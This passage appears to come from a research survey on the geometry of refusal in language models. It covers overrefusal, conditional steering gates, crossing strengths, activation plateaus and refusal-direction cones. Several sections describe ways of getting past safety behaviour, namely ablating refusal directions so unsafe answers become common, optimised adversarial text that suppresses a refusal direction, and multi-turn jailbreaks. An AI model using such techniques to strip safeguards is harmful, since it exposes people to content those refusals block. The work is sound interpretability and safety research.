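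The effect was small. Llama 2 refused 32.6% of MORBench prompts before training, 32.3% after training on random prompts and 31.8% after training on selected ones. If the test used the 1,200 English prompts, the last two results differ by six prompts. Qwen2.5 went from 25.4% to 24.7% with random prompts and 23.9% with selected ones. On the 1,000 or so hardest prompts from OR-Bench, training on selected prompts reduced refusals by 1.3 percentage points more than training on random ones in both models. The differences all favour RASS, but Pan and colleagues give no margins of error.

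Another, simpler explanation for the advantage is that the selected prompts produce more refusals, and therefore more training pairs in which an answer is preferred to a refusal. Llama 2 answers about 94% of the unselected prompts, so most of the random pairs would contrast two answers and provide little training signal about refusal, unless the team filtered them. Any method of finding refused prompts would provide more useful pairs, whether or not the prompts were near a boundary.

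More seriously, Pan and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmful requests after training. They reported results on the original harmful requests only for the untrained models, of which Llama 2 answered about 4% of the English ones. Overrefusal could therefore have fallen because training made the models slightly more willing to answer everything. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that adding more harmless but risky-sounding examples to safety training reduced overrefusal but sharply increased the success of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation.

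### Using a direction as a threshold

A cut-off along a direction defines a boundary. Several systems use such a cut-off to avoid steering every prompt, because a vector that causes refusal also makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. A condition vector $c$ detects a kind of prompt, and a behaviour vector $v$ makes the model refuse. Their method, CAST, computes the cosine similarity $s$ between the activation and its own projection onto $c$, and steers only if $s$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

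$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because the projection always lies on the same side as the activation, $s$ equals $|\cos(h, c)|$. An activation that points against $c$ therefore scores the same as one that points equally strongly along it, and harmful prompts may score higher or lower than harmless ones. (In practice Lee and colleagues apply a further transformation to the projection.) A search over the training prompts determines the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the resulting rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

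This worked well on new prompts. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. The researcher can move this boundary by raising or lowering $\theta$, which changes how many prompts trigger the refusal vector.

Because of that freedom, the threshold is also weak evidence of where the model's own boundary lies. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for legal opinions and health questions just as easily as for hate speech, and could make a model refuse everything except one chosen subject. The method separates any groups of prompts the researcher labels, provided their activations differ enough. It worked better for subjects whose prompts were further in meaning from the rest, which suggests that the condition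 vectors largely track subject matter.

The threshold can also fail badly on prompts unlike those used to set it. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the harmless prompts for both training and testing all came from Alpaca. When Kwon and colleagues applied CAST to Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports the same collapse and attributes it to the threshold, which placed most maths problems on the harmful side, so the model refused them. Maths problems are neither Alpaca instructions nor harmful requests, so the search for a threshold did not determine which side they should fall on.

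*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found the opposite error in other models. When CAST was used to reduce toxic text, it often failed to trigger, especially in Gemma 2 2B. The best thresholds achieved F1 scores of only 70% to 73%, where F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The search also produced a rule that steers below the threshold in two models and above it in the third.

### Cutting off at zero

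Kwon and colleagues avoid searching for a threshold. ALTSTEER, their system for turning bare refusals into constructive ones, averages the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction over all $L$ layers,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos\left(h_\ell(x),\, r_\ell\right),$$

and steers if the average is above zero. Because their refusal direction contrasts refused with answered harmful prompts, the score should reflect the model's behaviour more than the subject of the prompt. It left maths almost untouched, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 74.3% on GSM8K.

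Zero was the best of the five cut-offs that Kwon and colleagues tried. In Llama-3.1-8B it classified 89.5% of prompts correctly, compared with 74.4% at −0.1 and 86.1% at 0.1. In Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 92.0%, 44.1% and 83.9%. The steep drop at −0.1 suggests that zero happens to suit these models, but a cosine of zero has no special meaning for refusal. It marks activations that are perpendicular to the refusal direction when measured from the origin, and a model's typical activation may be far from the origin. When they used only the layer at which they steer Qwen2.5-7B, nearly every prompt scored above zero, and accuracy fell to 39.4%. Averaging over layers avoided this problem. Using the last layer alone was slightly more accurate, but they preferred the average because it triggered on fewer harmless prompts.

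These percentages also compare the gate's decisions with the prompts' harmful or harmless labels, not with the model's responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate failed to trigger on 23.5% of harmful prompts. Since it triggers when the model already leans towards refusing, the prompts it misses may well include those the model would wrongly answer. That matters less for a system that improves the wording of refusals than it would for a safeguard against jailbreaks.

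The problem of choosing a zero point for the projection is clearest in models that take images as well as text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) extracted refusal directions from text and applied them to images in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. Both safe and unsafe images had large projections onto the refusal direction. Steering Gemma 3 in proportion to the projection at one layer made it refuse 96.4% of safe images.

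Their system, MARS, moves the zero point. It subtracts the average activation $\mu$ on randomly coloured images, which have visual structure but no content, and then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$s = \max\left(0,\; (h - \mu)^\top r\right) r,$$

where $r$ is the refusal direction at length 1. After this correction, unsafe images mostly had positive projections and safe ones negative, and steering leaves an image with a negative projection unchanged. In terms of the flat boundary $w^\top h + b = 0$, D'Incà and colleagues have set $w = r$ and $b = -r^\top \mu$. The text gave them the direction, but they needed images to place the boundary along it.

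MARS is close to an on–off switch, like CAST, but its cut-off comes from neutral images instead of a search. A ReLU alone would give a larger push the further an image's projection lies past the boundary at zero. But MARS rescales the push to equal the distance from the activation to the nearer of two centres, the average accepted text prompt and the average refused one. This cancels out the size of the projection, so an image just past the boundary can get as large a push as one far beyond it.

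### Why harmless prompts fall on the wrong side

Pan and colleagues attribute overrefusal to a boundary that is too conservative, which suggests that moving it would help. X-Boundary and ProSafePrune instead start from the problem that the activations for harmless and harmful prompts overlap. Where they overlap, moving the boundary trades refusals of harmless prompts for answers to harmful ones, or the reverse.

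Lu and colleagues attribute overrefusal to the training that developers use to defend against jailbreaks. This training changes how a model represents harmful content but doesn't teach it to keep similar harmless content separate, so the representations of both change together. They trained three models with four existing defences and found that all four raised overrefusal. One of these, gradient ascent, cut the success rate of a multi-turn attack on Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 38%. But the model then refused between 58% and 85% of harmless prompts on four tests, so a low attack success rate may mean only that a model refuses nearly everything.

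X-Boundary adds a term to the training objective that penalises overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; \cos\left(R_\theta(x_i^{r}),\, R(x_i^{b})\right)\right).$$

$R_\theta(x_i^{r})$ is the trained model's representation of a refusal to a harmful request, and $R(x_i^{b})$ is the original model's representation of a risky-sounding but harmless request with a helpful answer. The penalty disappears once the two are perpendicular. Two other terms erase the original representations of harmful answers and keep those of safe content unchanged.

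In Llama-3-8B, X-Boundary and the strongest existing defence both cut one attack's success rate from 58.5% to 16.5%. Averaged over four tests, overrefusal was 14.8% with X-Boundary, 34.8% with the other defence and 9.4% before any training. The best evidence for the explanation comes from removing only the separation term. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the term reduced overrefusal from 18.0% to 10.4% on XSTest and from 25.0% to 15.0% on another test, while attack success rose by at most two percentage points. This is firmer evidence than a plot showing that the representations overlap, because separating them reduced the errors. But these representations include the replies, so the training may have worked by separating the text of refusals and answers, not the prompts that lead to them.

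Chen and colleagues attribute overrefusal to the model's weights. They trained probes to tell harmful instructions from safe ones, then applied them to harmless instructions containing risky words, such as how to "kill the lights". Probes in early layers classed these as harmful, while those in middle layers distinguished them better from harmful instructions. In deeper layers, the harmful signal grew again in LLaMA-2-7B but stayed much lower in LLaMA-3-8B. LLaMA-2-7B also refused 38.5% of prompts on an overrefusal test, compared with 10.5% for LLaMA-3-8B. Two models are too few to establish a link between the late-layer signal and overrefusal, and a probe in a late layer may be detecting the upcoming refusal instead of harmfulness.

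ProSafePrune tests the explanation by editing the weights. It weakens components that harmful and risky-sounding instructions share, but leaves alone those used for ordinary safe ones. After the edit, LLaMA-2-7B answered 73% of hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 11%, and refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, down from 100%. When Chen and colleagues removed the harmful components without checking whether risky-sounding prompts shared them, the model answered 90.5% of the OR-Bench prompts but refused only 79.5% of the AdvBench requests. So the signals behind mistaken and justified refusals overlap, but a careful edit can partly separate them.

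*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) proposes how the overlap could arise during training. The updates that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are concentrated in a small subspace, which captured 82% to 89% of their total squared length in three models. Harmless prompts with activity in the same subspace are pulled towards refusal too. For 70% to 84% of overrefused prompts, this pull outweighed the other effects of the update. The theory predicted individual changes only loosely, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.37 between predicted and observed shifts.

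The two repairs suggest that overrefusal is more than a misplaced threshold, but AdvBench is a weak test of this idea. Its requests are openly harmful and probably lie far from the boundary, so a model could become more permissive in general and still refuse them. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found this pattern in models steered to reduce overrefusal, which still refused most plainly harmful requests but became significantly easier to jailbreak.

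## What happens when an activation is pushed from compliance to refusal?

One way to measure how far a prompt lies from the boundary is to push its activation along a steering vector until the model switches from complying to refusing. The steering strength at which this happens is a kind of distance. How to interpret this distance depends on the boundary's shape, and the simplest shape is a flat surface.

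### The crossing strength

Suppose a model refuses whenever $w^\top h + b$ exceeds 0. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, so the deciding quantity becomes

$$w^\top (h + \alpha v) + b = (w^\top h + b) + \alpha\, w^\top v.$$

Each unit of strength adds $w^\top v$. The reply changes where the total reaches zero, which gives the crossing strength

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{w^\top h + b}{w^\top v}.$$

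If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, the denominator is zero and no strength is enough.

If $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2. A prompt with the activation $(0.5, 1)$ has $w^\top h + b = -1.5$, so the model answers it. Steering along $v = (1, 0)$ reaches the boundary at $(2, 1)$ with a strength of 1.5. Steering along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which also has length 1, reaches it at $(2, 3)$ with a strength of $1.5/0.6 = 2.5$. The second vector is at an angle to $w$, so the activation has to move farther to reach the boundary.

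When the steering vector $v$ has length 1, the crossing strength is the distance to the boundary along $v$. This equals the shortest distance to the boundary divided by the cosine similarity between $v$ and $w$, so it is never less than the shortest distance.

A single crossing does not determine the boundary's orientation, $w$. A second model with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -2$ has a tilted boundary that also passes through $(2, 1)$, so steering the same prompt along $(1, 0)$ crosses it at 1.5 as well. Steering along $(0.6, 0.8)$ distinguishes the two models, because the first crosses at 2.5 and the second at 0.9. In two dimensions, two crossings at different points determine a flat boundary, but in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B, it would take at least 4,096 crossings, from varied prompts or along varied directions.

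Cheng and colleagues compared vectors that all induced refusal about equally well, yet some pairs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. If the boundary at that layer is flat, at least one vector in such a pair must be 42 degrees or more away from $w$.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same formula to set the steering strength for each prompt. They train a probe, steer along its weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1, and apply the smallest strength that brings the probe's output to a chosen probability. When that probability is one-half, the strength equals the shortest distance from the activation to the probe's boundary. The model's reply may change sooner, later or not at all, because the probe's boundary may differ from the model's.

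### Where zero lies

The constant $b$ determines where the boundary sits along $w$. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, pointed out that most earlier work on linear representations was ambiguous about this constant. A linear function has no constant term, so it treats the origin, where every number in the activation is zero, as the point where a concept is absent. The constant in an affine function can move that point. They argued that refusal needs the constant because typical activations are often far from the origin.

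They measure position from the harmless mean $\nu$ instead. If $r$ is the difference in means, the position of an activation along it is

$$s(h) = \frac{r^\top (h - \nu)}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

which averages 0 on the harmless prompts and 1 on the harmful ones. If the model refuses when $s$ exceeds some threshold $c$, then $w = r / \lVert r \rVert^2$ and $b = -r^\top \nu / \lVert r \rVert^2 - c$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless mean was $(1, 1)$ and the difference in means was $(3, 0)$. A boundary at a first coordinate of 2 is therefore a third of the way from the harmless mean to the harmful one.

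Plain addition raises $s$ by $\alpha$ from its starting value, so prompts cross into refusal at different strengths. The activation $(0.5, 1)$, steered along $r$, crosses at one-half, and $(1, 2)$ crosses at one-third. Affine editing sets $s$ equal to $\alpha$, so both cross at one-third. Marshall and colleagues call a method "standardized" if the strength determines the behaviour regardless of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the curves of refusal against strength for harmful and harmless prompts were closer together under affine editing than under plain addition, but they did not coincide.

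The remaining gap between the curves may be evidence about $w$. Affine editing controls only the part of the activation along $r$. If the boundary is tilted, the other parts also affect where a prompt crosses, so prompts still cross at different strengths. With the tilted boundary above, $(0.5, 1)$ crosses at a strength of one-third but $(1, 0)$ crosses at about 0.78. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be flawed, which is consistent with a tilted boundary, or that the edit does not fully erase the information about refusal.

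The clearest evidence for the constant term in "Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function" comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. Directional ablation, which sets the activation's component along the refusal direction $r$ to zero, made the model write nonsense. Setting that component to its mean on harmless prompts instead gave coherent text, so zero was evidently an abnormal value for this model.

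### From a switch to a curve

If $w^\top h + b$ is the log-odds of refusal, the flat boundary also predicts how the refusal probability changes with strength:

$$P(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top v)(\alpha - \alpha^*)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve. Its midpoint is the crossing strength, and $w^\top v$ sets its steepness.

*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent time horizons, fitted curves with these two parameters to 468 combinations of model, condition and layer. The median $R^2$ was 0.99999. But the probability came from a probe at the final layer, not from the model's replies. Such probes usually have an S-shaped output, so the close fits mainly suggest that the final-layer activation moved steadily in the probe's direction.

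In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model steered with a difference in means, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. They then tested real models on 12 concepts, including evil, joy and lying but not refusal. They sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at each strength. The curves were mostly S-shaped, except where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

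As steering strength increased, the probability of most tokens related to the concept rose, peaked and then fell as a few others became dominant. According to the theory, the peak occurs at a different strength for each prompt. A first-token measure of refusal could be misleading at high strengths because the probability of "I" might fall while the model continued to refuse in other words.

The flat-boundary model no longer holds at very high steering strengths. Transformers rescale activations before using them, so a large enough vector outweighs the rest of the activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output then depends only on the vector, not the prompt, so it is not a decision about the request.

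Refusal can collapse before that limit. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B towards refusal with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features. Depending on the dataset, the refusal rate for unsafe requests peaked at 40% to 77% in the smaller model and 90% to 95% in the larger one. At higher strengths it fell to almost zero, probably because the push had disrupted the model's processing. This does not fit the simple picture of a flat boundary, which a straight line crosses only once. Anyone searching for the crossing therefore has to increase the strength in small steps and check that the replies are still coherent.

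### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

If the boundary is flat, each unit of steering strength changes the log-odds of refusal by the same amount. Experiments on other kinds of output suggest that real models respond less evenly. In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that small changes to GPT-2's activations had little effect on its output. They called the regions where this happens activation plateaus.

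Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the jumps between plateaus. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, then moved from one activation to the other in 50 steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved. One pair, tested in Qwen2-0.5B, was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For this pair, the output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one about a cloud of "mist" and one about a cloud of "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

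They interpret the flat stretches as stable regions, where the model's output stays much the same. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models showed almost none. They saw similar results in several other model families, with the notable exception of Gemma.

A sudden rise in refusal probability is compatible with both a flat boundary and stable regions, because the S-shaped curve is also level at both ends and steep in the middle. Log-odds can separate the two, since they should rise in a straight line with a flat boundary and in a step with stable regions. Janiak and colleagues made nearly this comparison for three of their dissimilar pairs, and found that the difference in log-odds between the two prompts' top predictions was also level at both ends and steep in the middle. They tested ordinary next words,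 so refusal would need its own test.

If refusal does behave this way, small pushes would be a poor basis for estimating the steering strength at which the model switches to refusal. The log-odds of refusal barely change inside a stable region, so extrapolating linearly from the initial slope would greatly overestimate that strength.

The sharpness also depends on where the researcher intervenes. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that in GPT-2 Large each successive layer after the intervention flattened the plateaus and sharpened the jump. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve, though still with a clear jump, when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1. A refusal vector added halfway through a network might therefore show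 a gentler boundary than one added near the start, even if the model's unsteered replies are the same.

### Regions that attract activations

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and an unusual length can itself cause problems. Rotating the activation avoids this by preserving its length. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations around a full circle in a plane that contained a refusal direction. They tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models mostly refused on one arc of the circle and mostly complied on the opposite arc, although the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Rotating in a random plane had little effect in five of the six models.

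A flat boundary would also divide a circle into two arcs, so this result can't distinguish a flat boundary from a curved one. The change from refusing to helping can be indirect. As the activation moved away from the refusal arc, most of the models first gave more replies that neither refused nor helped directly, such as offering a harmless alternative.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, used circles to map the space itself. Their circular probe, which is a path and not a trained classifier, starts at an activation $h$ and turns towards a perpendicular direction $u$ of length 1:

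$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert h \rVert \left( \hat{h} \cos\theta + u \sin\theta \right),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. Every point on the circle has the same length as $h$. They pass the points through a few layers of the model and measure how fast the output moves as the angle $\theta$ changes. Where it moves slowly, the layers bring neighbouring points closer together, relative to the rest of the circle. Where it moves fast, they pull neighbours apart. A slow stretch between two fast ones is what Finlayson and colleagues call an attracting basin, a region into which the layers draw nearby activations.

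In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from two pieces of real text usually lay in separate regions, with a barrier of rapid change between them. Artificial activations with the same average and spread as real ones generally shared a single region. Barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The separation must therefore come from more than the average and spread.

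### Refusal and compliance regions in Llama 3

Finlayson and colleagues then looked along a refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they computed as a difference in means. They mapped the space around each token of the model's reply to a harmless question about why the sky is blue. The activations lay in one region, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower region in the direction of refusal. The model refused to answer a question about poisoning someone, and many maps of that reply showed the activations in a region on the refusal side, with a shallower region on the compliance side.

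They then repeated the harmless question and moved only the activation of the reply's first token into the refusal region. The model refused, and the activations of the following tokens also tended to lie in the refusal region. Pushing one token was enough here, although many steering studies push every token.

The evidence for refusal consists of these few illustrated cases. Finlayson and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of requests, and they do not compare pushes that stop just short of the barrier with pushes that just clear it. Without that comparison, a strong push towards refusal could explain the result whether or not there is a barrier. The later tokens are also weak evidence, because once a reply has begun as a refusal, the text already generated makes further refusal more likely.

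For their quantitative test, they mapped the path from English to Chinese for several tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely next token was English on one side of the barrier and Chinese on the other. They then compared fixed steering strengths with an adaptive one, which places each activation at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. The table gives the share of outputs in Chinese and in other languages for 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The rest are punctuation and other neutral tokens.

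| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | FineWeb: Chinese | FineWeb: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method closed only about 9% of the gap in Chinese outputs between the tuned strength and the best possible one. On FineWeb, where the tuned strength was applied to unfamiliar text, the adaptive method closed about 41%. The regions therefore contain useful information about how far to push, especially on new kinds of text, but much of the variation between tokens remains unexplained.

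Language is also an easier case than refusal, because a single character shows which language the model is writing, while it may take a sentence to tell whether the model is refusing.

### Error correction

The flat stretches may occur because models correct small errors in their own activations. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap slightly, so each active feature also produces weak false signals of others. To compute with these features, a model has to suppress the false signals while letting real ones through.

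Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a consequence of this idea. If a model protects real features, a push along one feature should break out of the plateau sooner than a push along a mixture of two. They rotated early-layer activations in six open-weight models and recorded how far they had to go before a late layer responded strongly. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the pushes needed along two directions separately, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the parts of a mixed push that is just large enough, then

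$$\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{a_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, pushing an activation to refusal takes the same distance along a mixture of the two directions as along either one alone, and a larger $p$ makes the distance along mixtures longer.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as male and female or two different languages, and about 2.0 for random directions. For the contrasting prompts, $p$ was also above 2 in the other five models. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% longer than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true $p$ is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4, which would make the push 12% to 15% longer.

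They did not test refusal. If the result carries over, a refusal vector that mixes harmfulness, tone and the act of refusing would need a slightly longer push than a purer one. The vector's angle to the boundary would matter more. In the earlier example, a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $w$ lengthened the push by two-thirds.

Plateaus may have other explanations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models may have learned a general robustness to small disturbances, or that later layers may pull unusual activations back towards the ones that text normally produces. Either way, later layers would partly undo a weak steering push.

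### One strength for all prompts

Most steering experiments apply the same strength to every prompt, but the strength needed to cross into refusal, $\alpha^*$, depends on where the prompt's activation starts. A given strength changes the replies only to prompts whose $\alpha^*$ is lower. The overall refusal rate therefore reflects how $\alpha^*$ varies across the test set, and it can rise gradually even if each prompt switches abruptly. If 100 prompts each switch suddenly, at strengths spread evenly from 1 to 3, the refusal rate climbs in a nearly straight line from 0% to 100%. To measure how sharp the boundary is, researchers need to track each prompt separately and sample several replies to it at each strength.

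For some test sets, no single steering strength makes the model refuse every prompt coherently. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) proves this for diffusion language models, which revise many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right, but the same reasoning applies to a flat boundary. In the first example, the prompt at $(0.5, 1)$ crosses the boundary at a strength of 1.5 along $(1, 0)$, and a prompt at $(-2, 1)$ crosses at 4. If the text becomes garbled above a strength of 3, no fixed strength can make the model refuse both prompts coherently. Raising the strength to reach resistant prompts also makes the model refuse harmless ones more often, an effect that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found along every direction tested.

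Steering strengths do not transfer easily between layers either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used a fixed set of strengths to test how easily individual sparse-autoencoder features steer a model. In a model with 2 billion parameters, activation vectors were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. Because the study scaled each push to the length of the activations, the same settings produced pushes about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the replies lost coherence.

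Several methods set a separate steering strength for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the largest strength that keeps the steered activation within the normal range for the target behaviour. *AlphaSteer* makes the whole shift depend on the activation, so activations similar to those from its harmless training prompts hardly move. Both methods are designed to control behaviour without damaging the text, and neither measures how far an activation must move before the model refuses. The strength that *In-Distribution Steering* chooses can be well past the point where the reply changes.

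Steering that changes the start of a reply may not control the rest of it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards subjects unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer while the steering continued. Smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. The vectors were unrelated to refusal, but the result is a reason to score complete replies, not just their opening tokens, when testing whether a push has crossed the boundary between compliance and refusal.

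## Does refusal depend on one direction or on several?

More than one steering vector may be able to push an activation across the boundary. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Later studies found cones of directions that control refusal, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. These findings conflict partly because the studies count different things: how many directions can control refusal, how many a researcher needs to control it, and how many the model uses.

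### One direction is enough for harmful requests

Arditi and colleagues found a direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each of 13 models, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common.

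Arditi and colleagues presented this as an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or proprietary models. Their published abstract uses stronger wording, describing refusal as "mediated by a one-dimensional subspace", which is easy to read as a claim that no other direction matters. Neither of their tests could show that. Ablating one direction can show that refusal depends on it, but can't rule out that refusal also depends on others.

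### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in seven Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used gradient descent to find directions that made the model refuse when added and stopped it refusing when ablated, while leaving its replies to harmless requests unchanged. Ablating these directions stopped refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means. Ablating the difference in means also lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and this loss was 40% smaller on average with the trained directions.

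They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Starting from $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every mixture with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With three directions, this region is a cone shaped like the corner of a room. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cones so that every direction inside would control refusal, then tested 256 directions from each. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four. Larger models may support cones with more dimensions because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B).

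A cone contains infinitely many directions, so infinitely many can control refusal, but the model may still base its decision on a single number. Suppose it refuses whenever the first two coordinates of an activation add up to more than 4, and a harmful prompt has the activation (3, 3). Ablating either coordinate reduces the sum to 3, so the model answers. Adding 3 to either coordinate of a harmless prompt at (1, 1) raises the sum to 5, so the model refuses. The two perpendicular directions therefore pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, as does every direction between them, even though the model uses only the sum.

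### Independent directions

Perpendicular directions can affect each other inside a network because later layers transform the output of earlier ones. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ meet it if ablating one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer $\ell$ under study:

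$$\cos\left(h_\ell, u\right) = \cos\left(h_\ell^{-v}, u\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\left(h_\ell, v\right) = \cos\left(h_\ell^{-u}, v\right).$$

Here $h_\ell^{-v}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ when $v$ is ablated throughout the network. Training with this added requirement produced several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each weakened refusal much more than a random direction did, although the effect shrank with each additional direction.

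This result counts against the simplest reading of the single-direction claim. If refusal depended only on the activation's component along the difference in means, ablating a direction that leaves that component unchanged should not affect refusal. Some other part of the activation must also contribute to refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues go further and conclude that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal. Their main evidence is that refusal in Gemma 2 2B weakened with each additional independent direction they ablated. Ablating four or more weakened it more than ablating the difference-in-means vector did. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

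A model that uses a single sum would behave the same way. In the example, removing one coordinate from a strongly harmful prompt at (5, 5) leaves a sum of 5, which is still above the threshold of 4, while removing both leaves 0. The two coordinates are independent because removing one does not change the other, but both contribute to the same decision. "Independent mechanisms" could therefore mean separate sources of evidence for refusing or separate ways of producing a refusal, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

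It is also uncertain whether models use these directions on ordinary prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding specially optimised text to a prompt could make the first independent direction much weaker in the activations, and that the model then gave harmful answers 36% of the time. But they had optimised the text both to weaken the direction and to obtain an answer, so the weaker direction may explain only part of the effect. They also note that they trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

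### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these experiments concern harmful requests, but models also decline requests for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of requests from four benchmarks. Six cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks (such as transcribing audio), or treat the model as a person. The eleventh comes from XSTest, the overrefusal test.

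For each category, the team computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. Repeating this with different prompts from the same category gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99. Similarities between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, but ranged from 0.13 for general safety and incomplete requests to 0.92 for hate speech and crime. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model could not properly answer. CoCoNot, one of the benchmarks, supplied categories to both clusters, so the split does not simply reflect which benchmark the prompts came from.

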